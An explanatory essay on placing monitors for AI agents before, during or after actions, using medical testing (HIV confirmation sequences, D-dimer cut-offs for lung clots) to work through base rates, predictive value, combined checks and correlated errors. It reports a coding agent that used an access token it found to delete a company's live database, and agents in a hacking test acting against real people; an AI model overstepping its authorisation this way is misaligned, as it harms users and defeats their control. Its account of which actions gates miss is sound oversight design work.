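# Placing AI monitors before, during or after an action: lessons from medical testing

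## What a monitor checks, and when

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works on a task by taking actions as well as by writing text. If a user tells it to fix a software bug, for example, the model opens files, runs commands, reads the results and continues until the bug is gone. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also includes web browsing and collaboration with other agents among the things agents do, and notes that they may work in settings such as financial services and critical national infrastructure. An agent's mistake in these settings can do damage that a chatbot's wrong answer could not do by itself.

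A monitor is a person, rule, classifier or model that judges whether an agent's action or behaviour is harmful or unauthorised. A classifier is a program that sorts its input into categories, here usually "harmful" and "harmless". Some monitors are a few lines of code, and others are language models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now commonly review another model's actions, the reasoning it writes out before acting, or both.

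Anyone who installs a monitor has to decide whether it examines an action before the action runs, while the model is still producing it, or after it has taken effect. Hospitals have faced similar decisions for much longer, such as which test to order first, when to confirm a result with a second test, and whether to start treatment before the result arrives.

### One command from start to finish

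PocketOS is a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* relays founder Jeremy Crane's account that a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database with a single request to its hosting provider, Railway. According to Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's machine. The token happened to have the widest access Railway grants, and the agent used it to send a request to delete a storage volume.

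The earliest checks are on the model's input. The model receives the user's request before it produces anything, and during the task it also receives files, web pages and the results of its own earlier commands. A check at this point judges that material, since there is no action to judge yet. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a point where checks can run after a user submits a prompt and before the model processes it. Anthropic's engineers also describe a scanner for content that comes back from files, websites and commands during a task. If the content looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the scanner attaches a warning. Input checks can stop a bad request early and with little computation. A check on the user's prompt would probably have found nothing wrong at PocketOS, because by Abdelwahab's account nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

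Next the model generates the action. It produces text in small pieces, often starting with reasoning, and an in-progress check can run during this stage. One such check is the probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. "In-progress" also covers a check partway through a task of many actions. After agents in one of its hacking tests acted against real people, AISI committed to watching such tests as they run (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). People can watch an agent too, though *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that the software developers in its sample rarely did. They handed over small tasks that finished quickly, glanced at the progress or skipped it, and relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an abnormally long run, that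 a nine-second deletion does not give.

A language model only writes text, and a surrounding program runs the commands it proposes. A gate checks each proposed action after the model has written it and before the program runs it. Claude Code's gate runs "after Claude creates tool parameters and before processing the tool call", according to Anthropic's documentation. In the documentation's example, the user writes a rule for commands that begin with `rm`, which deletes files. If the model proposes `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which would delete a folder and everything inside it, a short script detects the dangerous form and returns a denial. The program then blocks the command and passes the reason to the model, and the agent carries on. A harmless `npm test` does not trigger the script. Because a gate checks only the actions its owner has routed through it, the PocketOS command, which was a web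 request, would not have triggered the script either.

A person can also check an action before it happens. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends this for sensitive actions, such as cancelling an order. The run stops at the proposed action, stores its state, and resumes from the same point once someone approves or rejects the action.

Then the action runs. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume at once, with no way to undo it. Claude Code can also run a check immediately after a command completes. This check can change the result that the model receives, but not what the command has already done. According to the documentation, any files written, commands executed or requests sent "have already taken effect".

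In the last stage, the effects of the action spread. PocketOS was down for 30 hours. Computing's report says the backups were wiped along with the database, whereas Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable, that Railway keeps further copies offsite, and that the customer got all its data back. After-the-fact review, which checks actions that have already run, happens at this stage, and how much it can achieve depends on what is still reversible. Railway has since made every deletion reversible for 48 hours, so a reviewer who notices one the next morning can restore the data, though not the business lost overnight. Without changing any monitor, Railway increased the recoverable share, which is the fraction of a harm that people can still undo or prevent when a later review catches it.

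A real agent repeats this sequence many times in a single task, and the full run of steps is called its trajectory. The stages overlap, so a gate on the tenth command comes too late to stop the ninth, whose output is already part of the agent's input. When a check takes effect also depends on whether the agent waits for it. According to OpenAI's documentation, input checks in its toolkit for building agents start by default alongside the model and its tool calls, so even a check on the first input can report after the work has begun. OpenAI advises developers to make the agent wait if starting it would be too costly or risky, and to run both at once if speed matters more.

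### How often a check is wrong

Monitors make two kinds of error, and one can be much more common than the other. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, is then 0.1%. Doctors call this prevalence.

A monitor now examines every action. It catches 90% of the harmful actions (its sensitivity) and misses the other 10% (its miss rate). It lets 95% of the harmless actions pass (its specificity) and flags the other 5% (its false alarm rate). The monitor therefore sorts the actions as follows.

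| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

The predictive value of the monitor is the share of its alarms that are correct. Here it is 90 out of 5,085, or 1.8%, so an operator who treated each alarm as proof of harm would be wrong nearly every time. An alarm still raises the chance that an action is harmful from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 56, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1 in 9,500.

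In general,

predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)].

When harm is rare and false alarms far outnumber true ones, this comes to roughly sensitivity × base rate ÷ false alarm rate. Raising the monitor's sensitivity from 90% to 100% would increase its predictive value only from 1.8% to just under 2%, but cutting its false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would increase it to 47%.

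The base rate matters just as much, but people forget it. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, cite an illustration from Germany's public health institute, in which a rapid Covid test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. If 5 people in 10,000 have the virus, 2.0% of positive results are correct; if 1,000 in 10,000 have it, 81.6% are. A test with far more false alarms can have a similar share of correct positives if the condition is more common. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* calculates the result for AI-read heart tracings among 50-year-olds, 0.5% of whom have the rhythm disorder in question. That is ten times the prevalence in the first Covid example, but the false alarm rate, 20.5%, is also about ten times as high, and 1.9% of the alarms are correct.

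*Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* points out that prevalence is a property of the population tested. Its example is a prenatal screen for chromosomal disorders, whose predictive value is 2% among 20-year-old mothers and 34% among 42-year-olds. A monitor's operator can use this by choosing which actions the monitor checks. Suppose that all 100 harmful actions in the monitoring example are among the 10,000 that delete or send something, and the monitor checks only those. It still catches 90, but false alarms fall from 4,995 to 495 and its predictive value rises from 1.8% to 15%, with no change to the monitor itself.

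Few people get this arithmetic right unaided. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* describes a survey that gave 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students almost exactly the agent example, with a disease prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a 5% false alarm rate. Only 14 correctly answered that someone who tests positive has a 2% chance of having the disease. Hefter and colleagues gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students, and the share of wrong answers ranged from 65% on the easiest to 93% on the hardest. Their sample of physicians is small and comes from two hospitals, but the result agrees with some forty years of earlier work. People usually mistake a test's sensitivity for its predictive value, and someone who buys a monitor with "90% detection" can make the same mistake.

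### What placement costs

Moving a check earlier or later changes three things, and the first is the resources needed to run it. Reviewing actions takes computing power if a model does it and working hours if a person does. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic tells users to expect its automatic gate to have a small effect on the amount of text processed, on price and on speed. Handling the alarms can take more resources than running the check. If a person spent two minutes on each of the 5,085 alarms in the example, they would need about 170 hours, or nearly two hours for every harmful action found. A gate has to judge each action it covers, one at a time, as it comes, while a review after the fact can take a sample or go through a whole trajectory in one pass.

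The second drawback of a gate is that it delays the work. A gate that takes one second per action adds about 28 hours of waiting over 100,000 actions, and human reviewers are far slower. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes human review of every command as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run at once. Anthropic sells the automatic alternative, so it has an interest in saying this, but the arithmetic supports it. False alarms add to the delay, because at a gate each of the 4,995 holds up legitimate work until someone or something releases it. In an after-the-fact review, the same 4,995 take up only the reviewer's time, because the work is already finished. A false alarm rate that is acceptable in a review may therefore be too high for a gate.

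The third drawback is the harm done before the check is finished. This is zero for harmful actions that a gate catches, and for those that a later review catches, it is the harm done in the meantime minus whatever can be reversed. If all the harms are equal in size and half of each can be reversed, a review that catches all 100 harmful actions in the example prevents as much damage as a gate that catches 50. A more thorough review can make up for being late only where most of the harm can still be undone.

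### Why medicine is a useful comparison

Doctors use cheap tests that are often wrong and better tests that are expensive, slow or dangerous. A stress test, which records the heart during exercise, is easy to give. Cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a tube through a blood vessel to the heart, is more accurate but has its own risks, and *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* notes that a stress test result does not always justify it. Doctors therefore have rules for combining tests. The right rule depends on whether a miss or a false alarm would be worse, as Mississippi State University Extension's *Principles of Diagnostic Testing Series* explains for livestock disease. Some patients cannot wait for tests, and medicine also has a long record of what happened when doctors treated first and tested later.

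Medical testing also has better data than AI monitoring. Researchers have measured the error rates of common medical tests on large groups of patients whose true condition they could establish by other means. Many AI monitoring techniques are new, and AISI describes their efficacy and limits as poorly understood. Operators of AI agents also seldom know the base rate of harmful actions, since those that no check catches may never be counted.

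An agent's operator can usually wait for a check more safely than a doctor can, so the comparison with medicine fails here. A disease continues while the laboratory works, so a doctor who waits for a result accepts some harm to the patient. A command held at a gate has no effect, so the operator loses only time unless the work is urgent, as when an agent is repairing a system that is already down.

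## HIV testing: a sensitive first test, then a specific one

US laboratories use up to three tests to diagnose HIV, and most people need only one. The tests detect different signs of infection, which appear in the blood at different times. According to the National HIV Curriculum's *HIV Diagnostic Testing*, a University of Washington training guide, the virus's genetic material (RNA) becomes detectable about 8 to 10 days after infection. A viral protein called p24 becomes detectable about a week later. Antibodies, the proteins the immune system makes against the virus, follow about five days after that.

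### The laboratory sequence

The laboratory starts with an antigen/antibody screening test, which reacts to the p24 antigen, to antibodies, or to both. The National HIV Curriculum puts its sensitivity close to 100% and its specificity at 99.8% to 100%. The test is less sensitive to very recent infections, reacting in 75% of people 24 days after infection and in 99% after about 44 days. If the test does not react, the laboratory reports a negative result and stops, unless the person may have caught the virus in the past 45 days.

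If the screening test is reactive, the laboratory runs an antibody differentiation test on the same blood sample. This test detects only antibodies and distinguishes HIV-1, the common type, from HIV-2, which is rare in the United States. Its published accuracy depends heavily on which samples the researchers chose. *Evaluation of the Bio-Rad Geenius HIV-1/2 test as a confirmatory assay* reports a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 96% for the most widely studied version. Excluding very early infections and samples that were also difficult for other tests raises both figures to 100%. *Advancing HIV Diagnostics* reports that the same test made no outright errors in a set of 224 samples, but it gave no clear answer for 11, and the researchers excluded 27 because the reference test was inconclusive. A Japanese study, *Comparative evaluation of the Geenius HIV 1/2 Confirmatory Assay*, found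 a specificity of 98.5%, from 128 correct results in 130 uninfected samples. With so few samples, the true figure could be from about 95% to 99.8%.

On these numbers, the differentiation test is not clearly more specific than the screening test. It is useful because the laboratory uses it only for people whose screening test reacted, and because it works differently, showing which of several viral proteins a person's antibodies recognise.

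If both tests are positive, the person has HIV. If the differentiation test is negative or inconclusive, the laboratory runs a nucleic acid test, which detects the virus's RNA. A positive result means the person probably caught HIV recently and has not yet made enough antibodies for the differentiation test. A negative result means the screening test was probably a false positive. *Technical Update for HIV Nucleic Acid Tests Approved for Diagnostic Purposes*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), puts the sensitivity of these tests above 99% for samples known to contain detectable RNA. They can still miss an infection in its first days, or in someone whose preventive drugs keep the virus at a low level. CDC gives no figure for specificity, but false positives do occur, for example in people who have had a cell therapy made using a virus that carries some of HIV's genes.

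Laboratories avoid starting with the nucleic acid test because it is expensive and complex, and because about 0.5% of people with HIV suppress the virus so well without treatment that the test doesn't detect it. The CDC does let doctors order it as the second test for someone with symptoms after a recent exposure, since it can confirm a new infection sooner.

*Routine HIV Test Results in 6 US Clinical Laboratories* (Wesolowski, Chavez and colleagues, 2020) counted the outcomes of this sequence for about five million blood specimens.

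| Outcome | Specimens |
|---|---|
| Screening test negative | 5,004,893 |
| Established HIV-1 infection | 32,421 |
| Recent HIV-1 infection, found by the nucleic acid test | 528 |
| HIV-2, or HIV of unclear type | 93 |
| False alarm on the screening test | 7,868 |
| Unresolved, because nobody ran the nucleic acid test | 881 |
| Total | 5,046,684 |

In these data, the screening test gave false alarms on only 0.16% of specimens from uninfected people, but about one in five of its alarms was false because fewer than 1% of the specimens came from infected people. The laboratories identified nearly all of these false alarms by running the differentiation test on 41,791 specimens and the nucleic acid test on roughly 8,400.

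The 528 recent infections show why there is a third step. If the laboratories had required both antibody-detecting tests to react, they would have given the people with these infections a negative result. These infections were only 1.6% of those found, but people who do not know they have a recent infection are the most likely to pass the virus on. The third step gives the laboratories a second chance to find infections that the differentiation test misses. They have no second chance to find infections that the screening test misses, because testing stops after a negative screening result, so the screening test has to be the very sensitive one.

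### Why WHO asks for three positive tests

Many countries diagnose HIV in clinics with rapid tests instead of this laboratory sequence. The World Health Organization (WHO) used to recommend three consecutive positive tests for a diagnosis in countries where fewer than 5% of people have HIV, and two elsewhere. *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (WHO, 2023) explains that WHO has recommended three for all countries since 2019 because fewer of the people who come for testing are infected. Most people with HIV now know that they have it, and in most testing services fewer than 5% of those tested are now infected.

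WHO wants at least 99% of positive diagnoses to be correct. Its modelled figures for 100,000 people tested show how two-test diagnosis performs as infection becomes rarer.

| Share of people infected | Wrong positive diagnoses, two tests | Predictive value, two tests | Wrong positive diagnoses, three tests | Predictive value, three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43 | 99.6% | 0.9 | over 99.9% |
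| 5% | 45 | 99.1% | 0.9 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 47 | 95.4% | 1.0 | 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 48 | 91.2% | 1.0 | 99.8% |

With two tests, the number of wrong diagnoses hardly changes from row to row, while correct diagnoses fall from about 9,900 to about 500. The predictive value therefore falls with the base rate, as it did for the rapid Covid test. The model is consistent with a Nigerian household survey that WHO cites, in which 1.4% of people had HIV and 94% of two-test diagnoses were correct.

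The third test adds little cost because few people need it. When 1% of those tested are infected, about 1,000 people in 100,000 take it, and the total cost of testing rises by 0.4%. Missed infections rise from 10 to 12. By contrast, a wrong diagnosis can put a healthy person on lifelong treatment.

WHO warns against using a third test as a tiebreaker when the first two disagree. Suppose each test gives a false positive for 1% of uninfected people, and these errors are unrelated. Among a million uninfected people, 10,000 test positive on the first test. About 100 of them are wrongly diagnosed if a diagnosis requires two positive tests, and only one if it requires three. With a tiebreaker, the 9,900 who tested negative on the second test take a third, and the 99 who test positive on it are also wrongly diagnosed. This nearly doubles the number of wrong diagnoses, from about 100 to 199. In one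 study that WHO cites, a tiebreaker accounted for 123 of 129 false positives.

The nucleic acid test in the American sequence also settles a disagreement between two tests, but it does so by detecting the virus itself. The first two tests can disagree without either being faulty, because antibodies take a short time to appear after infection. Another rapid antibody test would add little information during that period.

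### The "both" rule and the "either" rule

The same arithmetic applies to any two checks, including two monitors on an AI agent. We write their sensitivities as Se1 and Se2 and their specificities as Sp1 and Sp2. We assume for now that the checks err independently. This means that among harmful cases, one check is equally likely to raise an alarm whether or not the other did, and the same holds among harmless cases.

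Under the "both" rule, the combination raises an alarm only if both checks do. Check 1 catches a share Se1 of the harmful cases, and check 2 catches a share Se2 of those. A harmless case causes a false alarm only if both checks are wrong about it. So:

sensitivity = Se1 × Se2

false alarm rate = (1 − Sp1) × (1 − Sp2)

Under the "either" rule, one alarm is enough. The combination misses a harmful case only if both checks miss it, and passes a harmless case only if both pass it. So:

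miss rate = (1 − Se1) × (1 − Se2)

specificity = Sp1 × Sp2

Epitools' online calculator *Sensitivity and specificity of two tests used in parallel or series* uses these formulas and states the independence assumption.

We can add a second monitor to the example of 100,000 agent actions, 100 of them harmful. Monitor 1 is the original, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Monitor 2 has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%.

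| | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 alone | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Monitor 2 alone | 98 | 999 | 8.9% |
| Both must raise an alarm | 88 | 50 | 64% |
| Either is enough | 99.8 | 5,944 | 1.7% |

The "both" rule is the first setup here in which most alarms are correct. A person who spends two minutes on each alarm would need under five hours to review all 138, compared with about 170 hours for Monitor 1's alarms alone. However, the rule misses ten of the 98 harmful actions that Monitor 2 would have caught by itself, because Monitor 1 didn't flag them. The "either" rule misses almost no harmful actions but produces more false alarms than either monitor alone.

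An operator also has to decide which actions each monitor examines. In parallel testing, both checks examine every case. In serial testing, the second check examines only the cases that the first one selects. Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, points out that doctors can skip some second tests under each rule. The second test is unnecessary after a negative first result under the "both" rule, and after a positive one under the "either" rule. In the example, if Monitor 1 runs first, Monitor 2 examines 5,085 actions under the "both" rule but 94,915 under the "either" rule. When harm is rare, Monitor 2 can skip many more actions under the "both" rule, which is one reason some coding agents run a fast classifier before a slower one.

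Under either rule, swapping the order changes how many cases need the second check, and so the cost and delay, but it does not change the final errors. Under more complicated rules, the order can change the errors too. Kosack, Shanks and colleagues (2017), in *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines*, simulated WHO's older two-test approach, which used a third test only when the first two disagreed. At two of their six African sites, the share of positive diagnoses that were correct reached or came near the 99% target only when the most specific test came second. With the other orders, it was below 95%.

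### When two tests make the same mistakes

Real tests often fail on the same people. These correlated errors can undo much of the benefit of a second test.

Kosack and colleagues' data included 1,474 samples from people without HIV. One rapid test, Determine, wrongly reacted to 124 of them, and another, Vikia, to 61. If their errors were independent, both tests would have been wrong on about 5 samples. Both were wrong on 46, a correlation of about 0.5 (0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they coincide completely). A positive Vikia result is therefore weak confirmation of a positive Determine result. At the site in Guinea, each test had a specificity of at least 99%, but only 98.3% of the pair's diagnoses were correct.

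Other pairs did better. SD Bioline and Stat-Pak, for example, shared no false positives. About two-thirds of the samples that caused any false reaction did so on only one of the eight tests. Kosack and colleagues suggest that tests share errors partly because manufacturers use the same viral proteins or sell the same test under different brand names. Their collection included every sample that was inconclusive at the clinic, so difficult cases were more common in it than they would be in ordinary testing.

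A national survey in Mozambique shows how large the effect can be. The original plan, described in *High level of HIV false positives using EIA-based algorithm in survey* (Augusto, Iriemenam and colleagues, 2020), was to count people as infected if they reacted to two very sensitive screening tests of the same type. Of 11,690 samples, 2,518 reacted to both. The researchers then used the differentiation test, which was negative for 792 of those (31.5%). Using this test lowered the share of samples counted as HIV-positive from 21.5% to 14.7%. Both the similarity of the two screening tests and poor laboratory work contributed to the errors.

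Repeating a test has the same weakness. In *HIV misdiagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa*, researchers reran the clinics' own sequence of tests on samples that the clinics had misdiagnosed. All six of the missed infections they retested came out positive, so the original errors were probably mistakes in handling or reading the tests. But 8 of 13 false positives were positive again. Retesting can correct a handling or reading mistake, but a sample that reacts for a reason other than HIV will usually react again. WHO advises a retest by a different health worker before treatment starts, and says that this does not replace the three tests.

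To correct the formulas, add a covariance. For two checks, this is the share of cases on which both raise an alarm, minus the share that independence predicts. It needs two values, one for harmful cases (c⁺) and one for harmless cases (c⁻):

"both" rule: sensitivity = Se1 × Se2 + c⁺

"both" rule: false alarm rate = (1 − Sp1) × (1 − Sp2) + c⁻

"either" rule: miss rate = (1 − Se1) × (1 − Se2) + c⁺

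"either" rule: specificity = Sp1 × Sp2 + c⁻

The same c⁺ appears in the miss rate because, if two checks agree more often than chance predicts when they are right, they must also agree more often when they are wrong. Each covariance can be calculated from a correlation, ρ:

c⁺ = ρ⁺ × √[Se1 × (1 − Se1) × Se2 × (1 − Se2)]

c⁻ = ρ⁻ × √[Sp1 × (1 − Sp1) × Sp2 × (1 − Sp2)]

A positive correlation between the two checks reduces the main benefit of each rule. The "both" rule is meant to prevent false alarms but lets through those that the checks share, and the "either" rule is meant to prevent misses but still misses any harmful case that both checks miss. Correlation also has a small benefit, because the "both" rule catches slightly more harmful cases and the "either" rule raises slightly fewer false alarms.

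Suppose the two monitors in the example have a modest correlation of 0.2 for both kinds of case. The results change as follows.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both" rule: harmful actions caught | 88 | 89 |
| "Both" rule: false alarms | 50 | 483 |
| "Both" rule: predictive value | 64% | 16% |
| "Either" rule: harmful actions missed | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| "Either" rule: false alarms | 5,944 | 5,511 |

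The false alarms under the "both" rule increase almost tenfold. If the monitors' errors were independent, only 0.05% of harmless actions would fool both, so even a small overlap is large by comparison. At worst, Monitor 1 would raise an alarm on every harmless action that fools Monitor 2, giving 999 false alarms, as many as with Monitor 2 alone. The same caution applies to WHO's table, where the third test cuts wrong diagnoses about fiftyfold. We would expect that reduction from a test with a 2% false alarm rate if its errors were independent of the other tests' errors. Kosack and colleagues note that the models behind WHO's 2015 guidelines assumed no shared false reactions. WHO now tells countries to check for shared false reactions before they choose their three tests.

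In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) measured the correlation directly for a stool test that detects traces of blood, a possible sign of bowel cancer. They had two results for each of 1,309 patients with symptoms. Among the 1,299 without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second time. If the two results were independent, about 11 would have tested positive both times, but 63 did, a correlation of 0.479. Presumably many of these patients were bleeding for some other reason, and a second test of the same kind would detect the blood again.

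Fanshawe and colleagues also compared predicted and actual results for the "either" rule. Based on the first round of tests and assuming independence, a second test should have raised sensitivity from 90% to 99% and cut specificity to 81.1%. Sensitivity stayed at 90%, because the second test also missed the one cancer that the first had missed. Specificity fell only to 86.4%. The repeat test therefore added 48 false alarms and found no additional cancers. Only ten patients had cancer, so the sensitivity could plausibly be anything from 60% to 98%, and the measured correlation of 0.667 among them is very uncertain.

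Anyone who combines monitors would have a similar problem. Harmless actions are plentiful, so an operator can run two monitors on a few thousand of them and count the shared false alarms. Shared misses are harder to measure because harmful actions are rare. When the correlation is unknown, Fanshawe and colleagues recommend calculating the results for a range of plausible values instead of assuming zero.

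Serial testing can also hide shared errors from the people who run it. The American laboratories did no further tests on the five million specimens that screened negative, so we cannot tell from their records how many infections the screening test missed, or whether another test would have found them. Wesolowski and colleagues also appear to have counted every specimen that was positive on both antibody tests as a true infection, which would include anyone with two false positives. *Repeated false reactive ADVIA centaur® and bio-rad Geenius™ HIV tests* describes one such patient, who was taking anabolic steroids and repeatedly tested positive on both without having HIV. To find shared misses, a laboratory or an agent's operator has to run the second check on a random sample of the cases that the first one cleared, and establish the truth about them in some other way.

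## Suspected lung clots: which test to order first

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. It can kill, but its most common symptoms, chest pain and breathlessness, usually have some other cause. Fewer than 10% of the people doctors investigate for a clot have one, according to the current American guideline, *Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (Creager and colleagues, 2026).

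CT pulmonary angiography is an accurate test for lung clots. Staff inject a dye and take X-ray images of the lung arteries within a few minutes. *The Potential Effect on the Number of Computerized Tomography Pulmonary Angiography* cites a sensitivity of 96% to 100% and a specificity of 89% to 98%. But the scan exposes the patient to radiation, the dye can damage the kidneys, and modern scanners also find tiny clots that may not need treatment. Doctors therefore use two cheaper checks to decide who needs the scan.

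### From the bedside to the scanner

The doctor first estimates how likely a clot is, often with the Wells score. A patient gets 3 points for signs of a clot in the leg, and another 3 if a clot in the lung seems more likely than any other diagnosis. A fast pulse, recent surgery or immobility, and an earlier clot add 1.5 points each. Cancer and coughing up blood add 1 point each. A total above 6 means a high probability.

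If the probability is not high, the patient has a blood test for D-dimer, a protein fragment that appears as the body breaks down clots. Righini, Robert-Ebadi and Le Gal (2024), in *Age-Adjusted and Clinical Probability Adapted D-Dimer Cutoffs to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism*, put the typical sensitivity of good D-dimer tests at 96% to 99%. Their specificity is only 35% to 40%, because infection, cancer, pregnancy, recent surgery and old age also raise D-dimer. A positive result is therefore weak evidence of a clot, and the patient goes on to have the scan. A negative result makes a clot so unlikely that the doctor can stop testing for one.

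Patients with a high probability of a clot skip the D-dimer blood test because a negative result wouldn't lower that probability enough to rule out a clot. If the test has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 40%, a negative result lowers a 10% probability to 0.3%, but a 50% probability only to 2.4%. Creager and colleagues accept a failure rate of 2%, and they recommend an immediate scan for anyone whose probability is above 50%.

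### A higher cut-off for patients at low risk

A D-dimer test measures a concentration, so a positive result depends on a chosen cut-off, usually 500 nanograms per millilitre. A higher cut-off would spare more healthy patients a scan but miss more clots, and how many more depends on how common clots are among the patients tested. Two large studies therefore raised the cut-off only for patients at low risk.

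The YEARS study, published in 2017, is a chapter of van der Hulle (2018), *The diagnostic and therapeutic management of pulmonary embolism*. Doctors at 12 Dutch hospitals checked each patient for three items from the Wells score: signs of a clot in the leg, coughing up blood, and a clot in the lung as the most likely diagnosis. The cut-off was 1,000 for patients with none of these and 500 for everyone else. Among 3,465 patients, 3.2% of those with none of the items had a clot at first testing, compared with 23% of those with at least one. If a higher cut-off lowered the test's sensitivity by four percentage points, the test would miss about one more clot per 1,000 patients in the first group and nine more in the second.

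Under the YEARS rule, 48% of patients needed no scan. The Wells score with a single D-dimer cut-off of 500 would have spared only 34%, so the YEARS rule avoided 477 more scans. The researchers followed patients for three months to find missed clots. Of the 1,629 patients who needed no scan under the rule, seven (0.43%) had a clot, and doctors found three of those clots only because they had ordered scans against the rule. Three of the seven patients died. Reviewers attributed two of the deaths to a clot because they could not exclude it, though both patients were already gravely ill. Four of the seven, including all three who died, had D-dimer levels between 500 and 1,000, so the old cut-off would have sent them for a scan.

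The PEGeD study, which Kearon and colleagues published as *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism with d-Dimer Adjusted to Clinical Probability* (2019), used the full Wells score in 2,017 outpatients in Canada. The D-dimer cut-off was 1,000 for patients with up to 4 points and 500 for those with 4.5 to 6. Patients with more points went straight to imaging. None of the 1,325 patients cleared by D-dimer had a clot in the next three months, but only 315 of them had levels from 500 to 999, so the true failure rate in that group could be as high as 1.2%. Guy and Scheuermeyer (2020), in an appraisal with the same title, add that the hospitals did not enrol every eligible patient in turn and that clots were rarer than in earlier studies.

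A French trial, *D-Dimer thresholds for diagnosis of pulmonary embolism based on a single question* (2025), simplified the rule further. Doctors only had to judge whether a clot was the most likely diagnosis. If they thought it was not, they used a D-dimer cut-off of 1,000. Otherwise they used an age-adjusted cut-off, which is 500 up to the age of 50 and ten times the patient's age after that.

| | YEARS | PEGeD | French trial |
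|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,465 | 2,017 | 1,221 |
| Clot at first testing | 13% | 7.4% | 7% |
| Needed a scan, cut-off of 500 | 66% | 51.9% | 50% |
| Needed a scan, new rule | 52% | 34.3% | 32% |
| Clots missed among patients cleared without a scan | 7 of 1,629 | 0 of 1,325 | 0 of 796 |

None of these studies had a control group, so the figures for the old cut-off are calculations of what doctors would have done with the same patients.

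The higher cut-offs look less safe in other data. *External validation of the YEARS diagnostic algorithm for suspected pulmonary embolism* (2020) applied the YEARS rule to patients from three earlier studies, and Righini and colleagues report that 1.2% of those it would have cleared had a clot. A similar test of PEGeD found clots in 38 of the 1,621 patients it would have cleared, or 2.3%. Of those 38, 36 were in a group of 414 patients whose D-dimer was below 1,000 but above the age-adjusted cut-off, so 8.7% of that group had a clot.

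Part of the gap may come from how the researchers found the clots. Doctors in the earlier studies presumably scanned most patients in that group, since their D-dimer counted as positive at the time. In PEGeD, doctors did not scan these patients, so a missed clot counted only if it caused symptoms within three months. Some clots may have dissolved unnoticed. An operator who relaxes a monitor and then counts only the incidents that come to light would also undercount its misses.

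The other likely reason is the base rate. Geersing, Takada and colleagues (2022), in *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings*, pooled data on more than 20,000 patients. Righini and colleagues give their results for age-adjusted cut-offs and for risk-adjusted ones, as in YEARS and PEGeD.

| Setting | Missed, by age | Missed, by risk | Cleared without a scan, by age | Cleared without a scan, by risk |
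|---|---|---|---|---|
| General practice | 0.5% | 0.4% | 44% | 62% |
| Patients referred to hospital | 0.7% | 3.0% | 30% | 49% |
| Hospital inpatients and nursing homes | 1.7% | 4.1% | 15% | 19% |

The "missed" columns give the share of cleared patients who had a clot. In general practice, the risk-based cut-offs spare many more patients a scan with no apparent increase in missed clots. In the other two settings, the share missed with these cut-offs exceeds the 2% limit. Righini and colleagues advise the age-adjusted cut-off wherever more than 15% of patients have a clot. The same caution applies to a monitor whose operator chose its cut-off on routine tasks and then uses it where harm is more common.

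### Which of two tests goes first

For most patients in this pathway, doctors diagnose a clot only if the D-dimer test and the scan are both positive, the same "both" rule as in HIV testing. A negative first test ends the process, so the order determines how often doctors use each test.

Suppose test A costs cA each time and is positive in a share pA of all cases, which it passes on to the other test. Test B costs cB and is positive in a share pB. The average cost per case is then:

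A first: cA + pA × cB

B first: cB + pB × cA

Putting A first is cheaper if cA + pA × cB < cB + pB × cA. Collecting the terms in cA on one side and those in cB on the other gives cA × (1 − pB) < cB × (1 − pA), and dividing both sides by (1 − pA) × (1 − pB) gives the rule:

A goes first if cA ÷ (1 − pA) < cB ÷ (1 − pB)

A test clears a share 1 − p of cases, so each side is a test's cost per case cleared, and the test with the lower figure goes first. Böttcher and Felder's *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* uses the same cost formula and includes in c any harm the test does to the patient. For two tests, the rule holds even if their errors are correlated, because the cost depends only on how many cases the first test passes on.

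The order of the two monitors in the earlier example can greatly affect both cost and delay. Monitor 1 raises an alarm on 5.1% of actions and Monitor 2 on 1.1%. Suppose Monitor 1 costs 1 unit per action and Monitor 2, a larger model, costs 100. With Monitor 1 first, the average cost is 1 + 0.051 × 100, or about 6 per action. With Monitor 2 first, it is 100 + 0.011 × 1, or about 100. If the units are seconds instead of money, the same sums give the average delay. Starting both monitors together would cost 101 per action and save only one second, on the 5% of actions that need both.

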